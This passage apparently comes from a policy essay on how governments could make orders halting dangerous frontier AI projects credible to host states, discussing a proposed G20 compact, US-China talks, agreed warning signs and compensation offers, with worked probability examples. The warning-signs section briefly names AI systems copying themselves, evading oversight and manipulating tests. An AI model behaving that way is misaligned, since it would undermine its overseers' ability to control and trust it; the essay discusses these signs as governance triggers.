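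Burnham also wants the G20, which includes the United States, China, India and Brazil, to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI when Britain chairs it in 2027. He proposes that people should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers should disclose risks and report incidents quickly, and independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. The compact would also commit governments to AI that serves the public. The institute is to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. Burnham accepts that the world cannot wait until the leaders meet in November 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

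The compact has no agreed text yet, so no host can invoke it. The institute's letter to Burnham may be more useful for now. In it, the institute warned that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them, but said it was still "highly uncertain". Admitting this uncertainty might make the institute more believable abroad, although a government that wanted to shelter a project could quote the admission as a reason to doubt the danger.

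An international inspectorate would take longer to set up. Belfield proposed an International AI Agency, modelled on the body that inspects civil nuclear sites, to monitor national rules and eventually inspect data centers, but he thought such institutions might take years or decades to build. For now, political barriers could keep out the experts a doubtful state would believe. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) note in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* that the international network of AI safety institutes excludes China. Amodei refused a Chinese think tank's request for access to Claude Mythos. Xiao writes that Chinese and American researchers have fewer chances to meet, and recommends meetings in other countries where they could speak without endangering future travel. The issuing state also has reason to be cautious about inspections, because an inspector who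 can copy a model's weights can take the dangerous model home.

### Issuing the order with a rival

A joint order from two rivals would be hard to explain as an attempt by one of them to get ahead. An issuing state with a weak case would have to show its evidence to the government best placed to expose the weakness, or offer that rival something in return for its signature. Suppose that a rival examines each order's evidence for itself and signs half of the orders against dangerous projects but only a tenth of those against safe ones. Its signature would raise the distrustful host's estimate of the danger from 8.1% to about 31%, enough to make the host refuse to shelter the project.

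The rival's signature raises the host's estimate this much only if the rival judges the project independently. If the United States and China both wanted to keep other countries out of frontier AI, they might sign whether or not the project was dangerous, in which case the host's estimate would stay at 8.1%. MK feared this about a pause that preserved the lead of American and Chinese companies, and an official in Delhi or Brasília might share that fear.

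Washington and Beijing have so far agreed to talk about AI, which falls far short of issuing orders together. An earlier dialogue began in Geneva in May 2024 but did not continue after the American administration changed, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. In September 2026 China's commerce ministry announced that the two countries had held their first dialogue since their leaders agreed to resume talks. Days later both governments said in almost identical terms that they had agreed to continue the exchange and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both statements. The two governments planned another exchange for November.

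Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel for notifying risks, or what each side would tell the other. On 11 November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he still hoped the two sides would build such a channel, according to 凤凰网's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026). If it works, Washington could use it to send Beijing the evidence behind a halt order privately, before a laboratory's founders made their own case.

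Specialists disagree about how much the US-China dialogue should attempt. MacCarthy and Schonander want a regular exchange of testing methods in which neither side makes its restraint depend on the other's. They blame part of the 2024 failure on the Americans sending technical experts while the Chinese sent political and foreign policy officials. The exchange they propose could not produce a joint order, but it might give both countries tests they trusted. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, instead wants agreements that would constrain Chinese AI development and, modestly, American capabilities.

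Xiao proposes emergency contact points between agencies and a joint technical working group, and asks governments to avoid new sanctions just before a session. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the United States tightened its limits on chip exports in November, shortly before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Chinese officials could easily have taken this as proof that safety talks would not soften US containment.

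### Agreed warning signs

Wagman thinks the United States and China could restrain AI without trusting each other, as long as they agree on what would be catastrophic. Neither benefits from a system that copies itself, evades oversight or helps someone cause a biological disaster. She would have them agree on warning signs in advance rather than negotiate a permanent speed limit. The signs could include a rapid rise in the share of AI research that AI does by itself, increasingly sophisticated attempts to manipulate tests, or an unusual jump in computing power. If they showed danger approaching faster than safeguards could keep up, both countries would slow or pause specified work.

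A halt order based on such a sign would be much easier to believe, because an insincere government could not invent a new standard to suit the project it disliked, and a host could ask whether the model met the agreed one. Wagman accepts that perfect verification is impossible, so she wants cheating to be detectable and to carry consequences serious enough that states do better by complying. Outsiders can observe a large data center fairly easily, but they would have to rely on a laboratory's records to learn how much of its research is done by AI. The plan therefore needs inspectors or informants, though it does not depend on goodwill. It is also still a proposal, and a host outside the pact could object that it had no part in choosing the signs.

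### Offering access or compensation

Offering a host state money or access to technology would reduce what it gained by taking the project, much as the Montreal Protocol's fund reduced the gain from staying out of the treaty. Roytburg reports that Pakistan complained at the Security Council in September that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology", and such an offer might also address that complaint.

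What a state can infer about motive from the offer depends on its terms. A government bent on containment would be very reluctant to give a rival advanced chips, whereas one protecting its industry might gladly sell them. The second government would give up more by offering free access to a competitor's technology. Belfield would let countries import the best chips only if they complied with his proposed agency's safeguards. This rewards restraint, but any state that the agency rejected would see it as a denial of technology.

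Offering access to finished models that have passed their tests would be safer than offering chips, although after the June restrictions a host would want some guarantee that Washington could not withdraw that access. Payments might encourage other governments to show interest in defectors in the hope of an offer. American politics is also an obstacle in China's case. MacCarthy and Schonander oppose trading chips for restraint, and quote Paul Triolo's view that Chinese access to the latest American models had become "politically radioactive".

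The table separates arrangements that existed in early December 2026 from those that governments or individuals had only proposed.

| Measure | Already in place | Still proposed |
|---|---|---|
| **Stopping comparable projects** | Small voluntary delays at Anthropic | The US pause that Lifland wants |
| **Sharing evidence** | International AI Safety Report; UN scientific panel; published postmortems | A defined process for explaining a halt order |
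| **Outside inspection** | Evaluators at Anthropic; Britain's AI Security Institute | Manchester Compact; Belfield's international agency |
| **Joint orders** | US–China dialogue; agreement to create an incident channel | Shared warning signs and limits, as Wagman suggests |
| **Access or compensation** | Nothing tied to respect for a halt order | Chips in return for meeting safety rules |

### When a sincere order still fails

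A host might trust the issuing state completely and still not be persuaded. The earlier host that began by putting the danger at 1% would raise its estimate only to 7.5%, which is too low for it to refuse to shelter the project. If its own engineers then ran the test from the earlier illustration and the model failed, the estimate would rise to about 36% and the host would refuse. With trust of only 0.3, the same test result would leave the estimate at about 11%, which is not enough. An issuing state can therefore sometimes persuade a host by proving both its good faith and the danger, when proving only one would fail.

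Even complete trust may not persuade a host that expects a large benefit from the project. The earlier host that put development first has a threshold of 35%, so it would still shelter the project if complete trust raised its estimate to about 30%. An offer worth 6, which the host would lose by accepting the laboratory, would lower the threshold to 29%, just enough to reverse the decision.

No realistic offer would work if the host valued the project at 100, perhaps because its leaders expected the finished model to decide a war. They would then shelter the project unless they thought the danger was almost certain, or came to believe that an accident would harm them far more than losing the war.
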